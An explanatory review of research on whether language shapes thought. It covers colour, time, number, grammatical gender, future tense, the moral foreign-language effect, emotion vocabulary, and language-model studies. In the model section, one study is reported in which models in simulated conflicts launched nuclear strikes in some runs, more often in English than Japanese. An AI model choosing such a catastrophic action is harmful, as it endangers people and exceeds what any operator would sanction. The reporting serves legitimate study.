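Experimenters can avoid this problem by teaching people new expressions and deciding who learns which. Rose Hendricks and Boroditsky taught English speakers to say that breakfast is "above" dinner or "below" it. The learners then linked earlier and later with the matching positions in a task that used no such expressions, even while they were rehearsing words. Metaphors can therefore create lasting associations, whereas the names of the Russian blues seemed to have an effect only while people were free to use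 them.

#### Long nights and big nights

Languages also describe duration differently. English speakers talk of a long night, while Greek speakers say *megali nychta*, "a big night". Casasanto, Fotakopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *The long and small of it*, asked English and Greek speakers to estimate durations from displays with misleading spatial information. Length distorted the English speakers' estimates more, and amount distorted the Greek speakers' more.

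Emanuel Bylund and Panos Athanasopoulos obtained a similar result in 2017 with Swedish, which resembles English in this respect, and Spanish, which resembles Greek. Length misled Swedish speakers, and the fullness of a container misled Spanish speakers. People who spoke both languages switched errors when the test language changed. This comparison is more convincing than one between countries, because each person's upbringing and schooling stayed the same. The effect occurred only when the durations were hard to tell apart, and it disappeared when the researchers removed the verbal cues, as one would expect if words mainly guide uncertain judgments.

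### Grammatical gender

The word for "key" is masculine in German and feminine in Spanish. In 2003 Boroditsky, Lauren Schmidt and Webb Phillips wrote that German speakers, tested in English, described keys as hard, heavy and jagged, while Spanish speakers described them as golden, intricate and lovely. The example became famous, but the researchers published only a summary of the experiment, in a book chapter. In 2014 Anne Mickan and colleagues tried to replicate the result and failed.

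*Grammatical gender and linguistic relativity* (Samuel, Cole and Eacott, 2019) reviewed 43 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Support for an effect of grammatical gender depended heavily on the task, and many of the positive results could be explained equally well in other ways. For example, researchers may ask whether a fork in a cartoon should have a man's or a woman's voice. Nothing about a fork settles the question, so a Spanish speaker may simply use the gender of the noun. Pinker raised the same kind of objection to the colour-chip experiments.

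*Feminine fox, not so feminine box* (2025) found that grammatical gender affected how Czech speakers thought about animals, whether or not the task asked about gender directly. The effect also appeared when they used their second language. For lifeless objects, the evidence was much weaker and came only from tasks that asked about gender directly. Individual animals are male or female, so a noun's gender at least resembles a property the animal could have.

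### Number

The Pirahã, a people of the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. Michael Frank and colleagues showed this in 2008 by asking Pirahã speakers to describe growing and shrinking groups of objects. When the group was shrinking, speakers used the word that researchers had translated as "one" for as many as six objects, so it probably means something like "few".

The researchers then laid out spools of thread and asked Pirahã adults to put down the same number of balloons. They were highly accurate when they could place each balloon opposite a spool. They made more errors when the researchers hid the spools or dropped them into a can one at a time, and the errors grew with the number of spools. The Pirahã evidently understood that the two sets should match exactly, but without number words they could not keep an exact large number in mind.

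The Pirahã differ from city dwellers in much more than vocabulary, so Frank and colleagues later used verbal interference to stop English speakers from counting under their breath. In the harder tasks, the English speakers then estimated, much as the Pirahã had. In 2022 Benjamin Pitt and colleagues tested 30 Tsimane' adults in Bolivia, who share a culture but differ in how far they can count. The adults matched quantities exactly only up to about the highest number they could count to, and estimated beyond it.

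Gentner (2013) describes language as part of a "cognitive tool kit", a set of symbols that adds new ways of representing things without replacing the old ones. Number words fit this description, since a person who learns to count can still estimate but also gains a way to remember an exact number, such as nine spools.

### Future tense and saving

In 2013 the economist Keith Chen linked the grammar of a language to how much its speakers save. English speakers usually have to mark the future, as in "it will rain tomorrow", while German speakers can say *morgen regnet es*, "tomorrow it rains". Chen proposed that marking the future makes it feel more distant, so people do less to prepare for it. He compared households in the same country with similar incomes, education and family structure. Those whose language did not require a future marker were about 30 per cent more likely to have saved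 in a given year. They also retired with more wealth and smoked less.

Chen had data from a great many people but from far fewer languages, and Galton's problem reduces the number of independent cases further. If all the languages in a family mark the future in the same way, a rough formula for the amount of independent evidence is:

effective number of languages = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of languages, *m* the number in each family, and *ρ* the correlation between the saving habits of languages in the same family. With 100 languages in families of ten and a correlation of 0.8, the effective number of languages is 100 ÷ 8.2, or about 12. A result that would be very strong evidence with 100 independent languages could easily arise by chance with 12.

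In 2015 Chen joined two critics, Seán Roberts and James Winters, to retest the result with methods that control for shared history and geography. The correlation generally became weaker. It held in several tests but not in the strictest, which used individual people's answers and accounted for language family, region and country together. The three concluded that experiments or case studies would be more useful than more large correlational studies.

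Pepinsky's (2022) essay *Language, Thought, and Reality* criticises the wider literature that links grammar to values and behaviour. It summarises an article in which he compared many linguistic features with answers to the World Values Survey. Most of the analyses produced highly significant correlations, whether or not any plausible theory connected the feature to the answers. A small *p*-value in such data is therefore weak evidence that grammar affects behaviour.

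A closer comparison comes from Merano, an Italian city where German-speaking and Italian-speaking families live side by side. Matthias Sutter and colleagues reported in 2018 that German-speaking primary school children there were about 16 percentage points more likely than their Italian-speaking peers to wait for a larger reward. The children shared a city, which rules out many differences, but they grew up in different families and attended schools that taught in different languages, so the gap in patience may not have come from the future tense.

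### How much the effects matter

In *Linguistic relativity*, Casasanto (2016) defends research in this field but notes that many scholars agree with Pinker that the theory is "wrong, all wrong". These scholars often accept the experimental results but dispute their importance. The Russian advantage, if real, is about an eighth of a second. The linguist John McWhorter argues in *The Language Hoax* (2014) that such small laboratory effects do not amount to different worldviews, and that language mostly reflects a culture instead of creating it.

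Gleitman and Papafragou (2013) argue more generally, in *Relations between language and thought*, that language is "sketchy" compared with what people think, so a speaker's thoughts can't consist only of what the words express. For example, people use the same verb for opening an envelope, a can and an umbrella, but they picture a different action each time. This argument is strong against linguistic determinism but weaker against the idea that words influence attention or memory, because even a sketchy description can direct attention to some details and away from others.

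Ünal and Papafragou (2016) distinguish two ways language may influence thought. It may make some categories more prominent, or it may provide an additional way to store information, as number words do. Neither would prevent speakers of different languages from understanding the same things. English speakers can tell light blue from dark blue and can give directions by compass if they need to.

### Which effects are sturdy

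| Effect | Replication | Evidence that language is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Number words help people remember exact quantities | Consistent across several groups | Strong, from verbal interference and comparisons within one culture |
| Colour names influence remembered colours | Found in several languages | Good, since blocking names can weaken the effect |
| Ways of describing duration influence estimates | Found for several languages | Good, from people tested in two languages |
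| Mandarin speakers use a vertical line for time more often | Common with newer methods, but not with the 2001 method | Partial, because reading habits could also cause it |
| Spatial vocabulary matches how people solve the animal task | Found in many communities | Disputed, because surroundings and instructions matter |
| Russian speakers distinguish some blues faster | Failed in the closest retest | Suggestive, from one small experiment |
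| Grammatical gender changes how people think of objects | Weak and dependent on the task | Weak, because people may use gender as a guess |
| Future tense reduces saving | Weaker after allowing for related languages | Weak, because culture could cause both |

The more reliable effects usually appear in tasks that are hard to do without the right word, such as remembering an exact number or a colour that is no longer in view. In 2023 Johanne Nedergaard, Mikkel Wallentin and Gary Lupyan reached a similar conclusion after reviewing 101 studies of verbal interference. Inner speech seems to help people do mental arithmetic and remember and sort things that have familiar names. They found less evidence that it matters in tasks that depend on fine visual detail.

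A study is also more trustworthy if its task has one right answer, because participants then can't treat a noun's gender or a colour's name as a hint about what the experimenter wants. Many trials, enough participants and a preregistered analysis reduce the risk of mistaking noise for a small difference in response speed.

The most convincing evidence that language affects thought comes from experiments that change the language while keeping the people the same. Researchers can teach some participants a new expression, test bilinguals in both languages, or interrupt participants' inner speech. Interrupting inner speech can only show how words affect thought at that moment. It would miss lasting changes like those Hendricks and Boroditsky produced by teaching new metaphors for time, so a full test needs both training and interference.

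## Human moral judgment and emotion across languages

Moral dilemmas suit these experiments because researchers can give people the same story in their first language or in one they learned later. In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) did this with two versions of a philosophy problem in which a runaway train is about to kill five people. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the train is to push a heavy man off a bridge onto the track. In the switch dilemma, pulling a switch diverts the train to another track, where it kills one person.

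The first experiment used only the footbridge dilemma, with 317 people in the United States, South Korea, France and Israel. Twenty per cent would push the man when using their first language, compared with 33 per cent when using a foreign language. The second experiment gave both dilemmas to 725 students. The table shows the percentage who chose to sacrifice one person.

| | First language | Foreign language |
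|---|---|---|
| Footbridge, Spanish speakers | 19 | 47 |
| Footbridge, English speakers | 18 | 40 |
| Switch, both groups | 81 | 80 |

Psychologists call this the foreign-language effect. It differs from linguistic relativity because it doesn't depend on the words or grammar of a particular language. If Spanish encouraged people to put the group before the individual, we would expect Spanish speakers to push the man more often in Spanish than in English, but they pushed him more often in English.

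Everyone in a classroom received the same language, so classmates' answers were not fully independent. If classes averaged 30 students and classmates' answers had a correlation of 0.05, the 725 students would count as about 296 independent ones under the formula for related languages in the previous section. The footbridge result would still be far too large to be explained by chance.

### Why a foreign language might matter

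Poor comprehension is the simplest explanation, since people who can't follow a story may guess. But about 81 per cent of people would have to guess to raise the footbridge figure from 18 to 44 per cent, which would also cut the switch figure from 81 per cent to about 56. Subtler misreadings are harder to rule out than guessing.

Using a foreign language might also make people think more carefully by slowing them down. On three short logic puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, 60 per cent of the foreign-language group solved at least one, compared with 47 per cent of the first-language group. *Does linguistic similarity matter in the foreign language effect in decision making* (Dylman and Samuel, 2026) cites later research that found no effect of language on these puzzles, so the two groups may have differed in ability. It is unclear whether careful thought makes people more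 willing to sacrifice someone. *Does a Foreign Language Make Us More Rational* (Dias Costa, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 44 studies in which interfering with how people think had no significant overall effect on such choices.

Costa and colleagues prefer a third explanation, that a foreign language dampens emotion. People sweat less when they hear childhood reprimands such as "Don't do that!" in a foreign language. If pushing someone feels less horrifying, people may give more weight to the number of lives saved. The switch dilemma is less disturbing, so language should matter less there. The effect was larger among students who rated their foreign language below average (32 points) than among the rest (20 points), as one would expect if words gain emotional force with use.

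#### A test of the emotional explanation

Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, measured people's feelings as well as their choices. Among 152 Chinese students, 9.7 per cent of those who read the footbridge dilemma in Chinese would push the man, compared with 22.2 per cent of those who read it in English. In the switch dilemma, about 57 per cent would divert the trolley in either language. Average distress was lower in English, at 4.9 on a seven-point scale instead of 5.4, but it fell equally for both dilemmas. Differences in distress did not statistically explain the language effect on the footbridge dilemma.

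This counts against the emotional explanation but doesn't refute it. After choosing, people rated how upset, worried and sad they felt. The theory is about a special revulsion at pushing a man, and someone can be sad about five deaths without feeling that revulsion.

Geipel and colleagues propose instead that a foreign language makes social and moral rules harder to recall. Children learn most of these rules in their first language, as prohibitions, and people remember events more easily in the language they experienced them in. On this account, a foreign language should affect judgments about pushing a person more than judgments about flipping a switch, because children are usually taught not to push people but aren't taught a rule against flipping switches.

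The researchers arrived at this explanation after giving 72 German speakers two more dilemmas, mainly to test whether the effect occurs only when the participant harms someone directly. One was about keeping cash from a rich stranger's lost wallet, and the other about smothering a crying baby so that soldiers wouldn't find a group in hiding. The foreign-language effect was significant only for the wallet, but the shifts on a seven-point scale were similar, at 0.52 for the wallet and 0.45 for the baby, and the effect did not differ reliably across dilemmas. The experiment therefore can't show that the effect depends on breaking a familiar rule.

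Research on lying supports their explanation better. The overview *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* (2026) describes a study in which people judging in a foreign language found selfish lies more acceptable but white lies less acceptable. A general increase in leniency would have made both more acceptable.

### Separating concern for outcomes from concern for rules

In the footbridge dilemma, a person may push the man because they care more about saving the five or because they care less about killing, and their choice doesn't show which. Gawronski and Ng (2024) point out in *Beyond Trolleyology* that people with strong psychopathic traits choose the sacrifice more often, though they are unlikely to care more about saving lives.

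Process dissociation, which Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski first applied to moral dilemmas in 2013, estimates deontological and utilitarian inclinations separately. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* explains that the method compares cases where the two inclinations favour the same answer with cases where they conflict. For example, they conflict when harming one person would save several lives, but both favour refusing when the same harm would only prevent some damage to property.

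Let *U* be the probability that concern for outcomes decides the answer, and *D* the probability that concern for rules decides it when outcomes do not. Then:

refusals in agreeing cases = *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*

refusals in conflicting cases = (1 − *U*) × *D*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *U*, and dividing the second by (1 − *U*) gives *D*. The invented example below shows three different reasons why refusals in conflicting cases could fall from 60 to 50 per cent in a foreign language.

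| | First language | Foreign: weaker concern for rules | Foreign: stronger concern for outcomes | Foreign: both concerns weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, agreeing cases (%) | 90 | 80 | 92 | 75 |
| Refusals, conflicting cases (%) | 60 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| *U* (outcomes) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| *D* (rules) | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.67 |

Sayuri Hayakawa and colleagues used this method in six experiments in 2017. Using a foreign language weakened concern for rules but did not strengthen concern for outcomes. Kirova, Tang and Conway (2023), in *Are people really less moral in their foreign language?*, found the same pattern among Russian speakers using English. *Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological* extends the result to regional languages, which are not foreign in the ordinary sense.

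Other researchers, including Rafał Muda's group in 2018 and Michał Białek's in 2019, found that both concerns weakened. Białek's group used a related model that also accounts for a general reluctance to act. None of these results fits the idea that people reason their way to a greater concern for saving lives.

Bialek, Milczarski and colleagues (2025), in *Utilitarian moral agents are perceived as braver and more moral*, show how weakening concern for both rules and outcomes can look like a greater willingness to sacrifice. Suppose that in the footbridge dilemma concern for rules has a strength of 10 and concern for outcomes a strength of 8. If a foreign language reduces both by a quarter, they become 7.5 and 6, and the gap shrinks from 2 to 1.5. In the switch dilemma, they assume that both start at 8, so the gap stays at zero. But 81 per cent of Costa and colleagues' students chose to pull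 the switch in their first language, so concern for outcomes must have been well above concern for rules. Narrowing that gap should have lowered the figure, but it was still 80 per cent in the foreign language.

Process dissociation cannot distinguish weaker emotions from forgotten rules, because both would lower *D*. It also cannot rule out poor comprehension. If 30 per cent of the answers in the first column of the table were guesses, *U* would fall from 0.30 to 0.21 and *D* from 0.86 to 0.72, which would look like a decline in both concerns.

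Dias Costa offers another explanation, that a foreign language makes reasons harder to express. Explaining why nobody may use a person as a means takes much more vocabulary than saying that five is more than one. The proposal is theoretical, and testing it would require recording people's reasons as well as their choices.

### What the meta-analyses found

*Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined 97 results from 19 papers with 9,672 participants. The overall effect was *g* = 0.23, meaning the groups differed by 0.23 standard deviations. Personal dilemmas, such as the footbridge, are those in which the participant harms someone directly.

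| | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personal dilemmas | 0.32 | 0.22 to 0.41 |
| Impersonal dilemmas | 0.11 | 0.03 to 0.20 |
| Everyday moral judgments | 0.12 | −0.03 to 0.28 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that there is no effect in impersonal dilemmas, but their interval excludes zero, so a very small effect is more likely. Circi, Gatti and colleagues (2021) obtained a similar overall figure of 0.22. Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura (2022), in *Not all bilinguals are the same*, also found an effect in personal dilemmas. The meta-analyses draw on many of the same experiments, so these are not three independent confirmations.

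A broader meta-analysis from 2022 covered 91 experiments with 13,886 people and included decisions about risk. The odds of choosing the sacrifice, or of avoiding a common bias, were 1.34 times as high in a foreign language as in a native one. Results varied so much that the predicted odds ratio for a new study ranged from 0.29 to 6.11, where 1 means no effect. If true effects follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, about a third of similar new studies would have a true effect in the opposite direction.

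A standard test in the same meta-analysis found no significant sign of publication bias. However, the least precise experiments all reported large effects, and imprecise experiments with null or reversed results were missing. The everyday judgments in Zhu and colleagues' data show a similar pattern. Two experiments by Costa's group, with 708 and 667 people, had effects of 0.04 and 0.01, while four of five comparisons by Geipel's group, with 48 to 78 people each, had effects between 0.51 and 0.72. The stories differed, but when large effects appear mainly in small samples, the published average is probably too high.

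#### Proficiency and similar languages

If the effect comes from weak emotion, poor recall of rules or poor comprehension, it should shrink as people master a language. Stankovic and colleagues found that it shrank as self-rated reading ability rose, but Circi and colleagues found no influence of proficiency. Meta-analyses usually compare the average proficiency of whole samples, which hides differences between individuals. Most of the experiments also relied on people's own ratings of their proficiency.

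*Bilinguals on the footbridge* (Teitelbaum Dorfman, Kogan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 57 experiments from 11 articles. Nearly 85 per cent of the experiments with personal dilemmas at intermediate proficiency found an effect, but the results at high proficiency were inconsistent.

In *Meanness trumps language*, Flexas, López-Penadés and colleagues (2023) found no effect of language in 52 students who had spoken both Catalan and Spanish since early childhood. Each student answered 16 dilemmas, half in each language. Learning both languages early could explain this result, but Michele Miozzo and colleagues (2020) found an effect among people proficient in both Italian and Venetian, a regional language. Venetian speakers may associate each language with different settings, such as home and school, even if they know both equally well.

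In 2020, Alexandra Dylman and Marie-France Champoux-Larsson found no foreign-language effect between Swedish and Norwegian, and proposed that similar languages share emotional force. Circi and colleagues' meta-analysis supports the idea that language similarity influences the effect, but Stankovic and colleagues' does not. Zhu and colleagues found almost the same effect for pairs from one language family (0.23) as for pairs from different families (0.21).

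Dylman and Samuel tested similarity directly. They found no foreign-language effect in English and a clear one in Swedish. Similarity had no consistent influence on the size of the effect. In the English experiment, the 73 non-native speakers lived in Britain and rated their English at about nine out of ten, so they may have been too fluent to show an effect. The comparison was also between native and non-native speakers, not between people randomly assigned to one of their own languages, so differences in background could have hidden or created an effect.

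### Whether people need words to see emotions

The foreign-language studies test whether familiar words evoke more feeling. Other researchers study whether emotion words help create the categories of feeling. Lisa Feldman Barrett, Kristen Lindquist and other constructionists argue that the body supplies only broad sensations, such as feeling pleasant or unpleasant and calm or agitated. In their view, people turn these sensations into anger or fear by applying learned concepts, and words help people learn and use those concepts.

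In 2006 Lindquist, Barrett and two colleagues made emotion words temporarily hard to access. Participants repeated a word such as "anger" either 30 times, until it began to lose its meaning, or only three times, and then judged faces. After 30 repetitions they were slower to decide whether a face matched the word, and in a further experiment they were less accurate at deciding whether two faces showed the same emotion. The second task is better evidence because it didn't require any words. People may still have solved it by silently naming each face, however, so the experiment shows that words help with the task but doesn't show that people need them to see anger.

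Lindquist and colleagues reported a more dramatic case in 2014. Three patients with semantic dementia, a brain disease that erodes knowledge of what words and things mean, sorted photographs of faces into piles. They mostly made piles for pleasant, unpleasant and neutral faces instead of separating anger, fear, disgust and sadness. But the disease destroys concepts as well as words, so the study cannot show which of these the patients needed to tell the emotions apart.

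Disa Sauter, Olivier LeGuen and Daniel Haun tested the opposite prediction in 2011 with speakers of Yucatec Maya, a Mexican language with no separate words for anger and disgust. German speakers distinguished the two emotions when asked to name them in photographs, but Maya speakers did not. The researchers then showed each participant a face that blended two emotions, followed by a pair of faces, and asked which of the pair they had just seen.

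People usually do better on this task when the two faces fall on opposite sides of an emotional boundary, even if the physical difference is no larger. For anger and disgust, this advantage was equally large in both groups, and it was no smaller for emotions without separate names than for emotions with them. This is strong evidence that people don't need different words to perceive such faces as different.

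The finding is weaker evidence that Maya and German speakers understand the faces in the same way. A person could notice that a wrinkled nose looks different from a scowl without connecting either to a particular feeling. Maya speakers may also have separate concepts of anger and disgust that they express in phrases. If so, constructionists would expect them to distinguish the faces.

Maria Gendron, Barrett and colleagues tested interpretation more directly in 2014 by asking Himba people in Namibia and Americans to sort photographs of posed expressions by emotion. Without emotion words to guide them, the Himba did not sort the photographs as theories of universal expressions predict. With emotion words, both groups came closer to the prediction, although large differences remained. These results are compatible with people seeing the same boundary between two faces, because they may still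 disagree about what the people in the photographs feel.

### Shared words in 2,474 languages

Joshua Conrad Jackson, Lindquist and colleagues compared emotion vocabularies on a much larger scale in 2019. They used colexification, where a language has one word for two concepts. The Persian word *ænduh*, for instance, can mean both grief and regret, and *dard* in Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, can mean both grief and anxiety. If many languages use one word for the same two concepts, their speakers probably consider the concepts related.

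The researchers collected such cases for 24 emotion concepts in 2,474 languages. For each of 20 language families, they drew a network that placed concepts close together if they often share a word, and then compared the networks. Emotion groupings differed considerably between families, so a dictionary may translate a word as "anxiety" even though its speakers connect it with grief rather than fear. But in all the families, emotions differed mainly in how pleasant they are and how strongly they arouse the body, much as constructionists would expect. This result could also fit a theory of inborn emotions, since fear and joy would differ in both respects under that theory too.

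Language families that are geographically close had more similar networks. This is Galton's problem again, so the 2,474 languages provide far fewer than 2,474 independent observations. The research also began with a fixed list of concepts with English names, so it could show how languages divide up anger or pity, but not whether they have words for feelings missing from the list.

Word data of this kind show which emotions speakers treat as related when they talk, but not what they feel. English speakers use "love" for their children and for pizza without confusing the two feelings, and the Maya speakers could tell apart faces that they described with the same word. To connect vocabulary with feeling, researchers would have to choose two emotions that share a word in one language but not in another. They would then have to compare how speakers of each language react to the same events, using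 bodily measures as well as words.

### How large and how general the effects are

The average effect in personal dilemmas is easier to picture as a change in choices. A common approximation converts *g* into a ratio of odds:

ratio of odds = e^(*g* × π ÷ √3)

A *g* of 0.32 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.8. If 20 per cent of people would push the man in their first language, about 31 per cent would do so in a foreign one. This increase is noticeable but less than half as large as in Costa and colleagues' second experiment, and most people would still refuse. In impersonal dilemmas, a *g* of 0.11 would raise the share from 80 to only about 83 per cent.

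Most participants have been students who learned the foreign language at school, but Bialek and colleagues found a related effect outside this group. They told 103 Chagga speakers in Tanzania about a man who sacrifices one person to save five from stampeding wildebeest. People rated him over a point more moral on a ten-point scale when they heard the story in Swahili, which they had learned informally. Unlike in most earlier research, the difference was similar whether the harm was direct or indirect. One interpreter translated the stories without an independent check, so wording could explain some of the difference. Another team found that willingness to sacrifice someone rose by 6.2 percentage points among the Hadza, also in Tanzania, but the result was not statistically significant.

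The effect is also less consistent in situations that people might actually face. Nebrija's *How speaking in a second language directly affects your moral judgement* describes an experiment with 160 Spanish-English bilinguals. Language influenced whether they would report a best friend's crime to the police, but not whether they would confess an affair to a partner. When people roll a die in private and earn more for reporting high numbers, some researchers have found less cheating in a foreign language, while others have found no consistent difference. A foreign language can therefore change how people judge a hypothetical killing without reliably making them behave better or worse.

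## Whether language models show linguistic relativity

People can see colours and feel fear before they learn words for them, so psychologists can ask whether a language changes abilities that people also have without it. A model trained only on text learns everything from language. Language obviously shapes its concepts, so the useful question is which feature of a language does the shaping. Researchers who say that models show linguistic relativity may mean any of these claims:

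| Claim | Example | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Switching languages changes the answer | A model condemns a narrator in English and clears them in Chinese | The same question in several languages |
| Grammar or vocabulary changes the concepts a model learns | A model associates keys with delicacy because its word for "key" is feminine | Texts that differ in grammar but not in content |
| What people write changes the opinions a model learns | A model praises a government because the local press does | Different texts in the same language |

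Only the claim about grammar and vocabulary is close to Whorf's. Waight and colleagues changed a model's answers about China by adding different articles to its training data, all of them in Chinese. Most of the questionnaires, dilemmas and refusal tests show that answers shift, but not whether grammar, content or something else causes the shift.

### Shifts that grammar does not explain

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes simulated conflicts in which models could launch nuclear weapons. In two of the scenarios, three Claude models launched in 5 of 180 runs in Japanese, compared with 52 in English. In one of those scenarios, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53 per cent of English runs and 13 per cent of Japanese ones, but Gemini Flash 3 launched at least as often in Japanese as in English. Japanese grammar can't explain these results by itself, because it is the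 same for both Gemini models. Japanese writing about Hiroshima and Nagasaki is a more likely cause, but Flash presumably learned from similar text, so other parts of training must matter too.

The language of a prompt can shift two models' answers in opposite directions. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compares prompts that name a country, written in either English or the local language. The local language made Claude's answers less individualistic and Gemini's more individualistic, by almost the same amount. Naming the country had a strong effect in all three models tested.

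Models also use different emotional vocabulary in different languages. In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026), models describing an ideal emotional state averaged 1.50 words for excited, positive feelings in English and 0.44 in Chinese. English speakers may write about happiness in more excited terms, but the counts also depend on how long the answers are and which words the researchers count in each language.

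### Grammatical gender

Grammatical gender allows a closer test of Whorf's claim, because the gender of a word like "key" seems to have little to do with keys. If German speakers think of keys as masculine because the German word is, they should also write about them in more masculine terms. Kann (2019), in *Grammatical Gender, Neo-Whorfianism, and Word Embeddings*, looked for this pattern in Wikipedia text in nine languages, including Spanish, Russian and Hebrew. For each language, Kann trained separate word embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise which words tend to appear near a given word.

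Kann then used a classifier to predict each noun's gender from its embedding. With embeddings from ordinary text, the classifier did up to 30 percentage points better than always guessing the more common gender. But neighbouring words often reveal the gender, as in Spanish *la llave bonita* ("the pretty key"). When Kann put the neighbours into their dictionary forms, as in *el llave bonito*, the classifier never did significantly better than guessing the more common gender.

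Kann reads this as evidence against the neo-Whorfian view that grammatical gender affects how people think about objects, but warns against overstating one study. The test may have missed a modest effect. In one version that used dictionary forms, the gender of Russian nouns correlated at 0.42 with a separate measure of how gendered their contexts were, but Kann did not find this significant.

*The Causal Influence of Grammatical Gender on Distributional Semantics* (Stanczak, Du and colleagues, 2023) found a link between nouns' gender and their adjectives in five languages, but the link nearly disappeared when the researchers held the noun's meaning constant. Knowing a noun's gender reduced uncertainty about its adjectives by 0.24 to 0.55 bits without this control, and by less than 0.001 bits in every language with it. Meaning alone could create such a link. If a language's words for small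 tools happened to be mostly feminine, "small" and "handy" would accompany feminine nouns even if gender had no influence. The researchers estimated meaning partly from surrounding text, which may contain traces of gender, but estimates from databases of word relations led to the same conclusion.

These results concern what people write. A language model also learns from the word endings that Kann removed, so it might link keys with women because *la* and *bonita* are used with both. Mihaylov and Shtedritski (2024), in *What an Elegant Bridge*, had two small models describe nouns in ten languages, then translated the adjectives into English to remove the endings. A classifier identified the noun's gender from Mistral-7B's adjectives 62 per cent of the time, or 58 per cent when trained only on the other nine languages.

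They conclude that the model has similar gender biases in different languages. But on unfamiliar languages, the classifier was only 49 per cent accurate for Hindi and 52 per cent for Latvian. They also did not control for meaning. All ten languages are Indo-European, and related languages often give the same noun the same gender, so the classifier may have learned which kinds of object tend to be feminine.

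*Beyond Content* (Saeed, Raza and colleagues, 2025) found larger effects in image generators. Compared with their English equivalents, masculine nouns raised the share of images showing men from 22 to 73 per cent. Feminine nouns raised the share showing women only from 28 to 38 per cent. All the nouns, such as French *une sentinelle* ("a guard"), described people, so the generators may have treated grammatical gender as a clue to the person's sex. The prompts also contained other clues, such as *un seul* or *une seule* ("a single"). Grammar changed the pictures, but this doesn't show that the generators had learned a different concept of a guard.

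### Future tense and patience

Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, tested Chen's theory about the future tense on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now obsolete. In 22 languages, the models chose between a smaller reward in one month and a larger one later. The 95 per cent confidence interval for GPT-4's yearly discount rate was 1.72 to 1.95 in languages that don't require a future marker, and 1.95 to 2.21 in those that do. At a rate of 2, a reward a year away is worth a third of the same reward now. GPT-4 was slightly more patient in languages without a required marker, as Chen's theory predicts.

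But the ranking of individual languages differed between the two models, and it changed again when GPT-4 explained its choices. Galton's problem applies here too, because four of the ten languages without a required future marker are Germanic and so are not independent cases. The English options began with "Receiving" and contained no future tense, so any effect of grammar would have to come from training. Goli and Singh could not separate that from the effect of what people write about money in each language.

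### Cause and effect in Chinese

In *Under the Shadow of Babel*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models learn a language's usual way of describing causes. They wrote 400 short chains of events in matching English and Chinese, such as a toaster heating, bread toasting and an aroma spreading. Each chain appeared once with the cause first and once in reverse, and the model had to name the final result. They expected reversal to lower accuracy more in Chinese, where people usually put the cause first. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

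| | English, cause first | English, reversed | Chinese, cause first | Chinese, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 91.0 | 88.5 | 91.2 | 76.8 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 93.2 | 95.5 | 93.5 | 95.5 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 95.5 | 97.0 | 92.2 | 96.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 95.8 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 81.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.0 | 63.8 | 56.8 | 61.8 |

The smallest Qwen model, the focus of most of the analysis, fits the prediction. In reversed Chinese chains, it gave too much weight to the first event in the sentence, as if that were the cause. Mistral also lost more accuracy in Chinese. But the larger Qwen models did better on reversed Chinese chains, so a bias that small models learn from Chinese need not limit larger ones.

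Even the small model's error may have little to do with a Chinese concept of causation. Models generally handle rare sentence patterns less well, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues say the reversed Chinese pattern is rare. When the small model answered correctly in both languages, its activations at the end of the chain were very similar. This suggests it can reach much the same understanding from either language, though the comparison leaves out the cases where it failed.

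### Comparing 196 concepts in 81 languages

Wang, Qin and Liu (2026), in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, compared vocabularies on a much larger scale. They ran single words for 196 basic concepts in 81 languages through two multilingual encoders, mBERT and XLM-R. Within each language, they measured how far apart every pair of concepts was, which gives 19,110 distances. They then compared the distances between languages:

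dissimilarity = 1 − rank correlation between the two languages' distances

A score of 0 means two languages order the distances identically, and 1 means the orders are unrelated. The average was 0.910 in mBERT and 0.932 in XLM-R, so the correlations were only about 0.09 and 0.07. Sociocultural concepts were more alike across languages (0.874 and 0.922) than concepts of nature and motion (0.924 and 0.977). The researchers suggest that shared ways of organising ideas make some concepts similar everywhere, while local experience makes others differ.

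We can learn little about morality from this result because the sociocultural group includes numbers, colours, time and tools, and the basic word lists leave out concepts such as duty and honour. Number words may be similar across languages because counting has the same structure everywhere.

#### The languages or the model

The low correlations may also reflect the encoders more than the languages. An isolated word gives an encoder little information, and a rare word split into several tokens may give it even less. The researchers had to drop Javanese because more than half of its words produced identical activations. A milder encoder failure of this kind in another language could be mistaken for a cultural difference.

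Training one model on many languages can also make the languages look more alike than they are, because the model may store translations close together. Wang, Qin and Liu found that closely related languages had more similar concepts, but they measured relatedness by how similar basic words sound. Related languages such as Dutch and Afrikaans also spell many words similarly. These words often share tokens, so an encoder could represent them alike even if speakers of the two languages understand them differently.

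Separate models for each language, like Kann's, would avoid this forced similarity, though each would still reflect the quality of its training text. A simpler check would be to compare mBERT with XLM-R in one language. If their results for English differ as much as mBERT's results for English and Korean do, the method reveals little about either language. The researchers say the results still need checking against speakers' own judgments.

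### Low-resource languages and second languages

Li and colleagues cite the human foreign-language effect as a reason to look for similar shifts in models. A low-resource language resembles a person's second language in some respects but not others:

| | Person's second language | Model's low-resource language |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Usually weaker | Usually weaker |
| Order of learning | After the first | Usually mixed with other languages |
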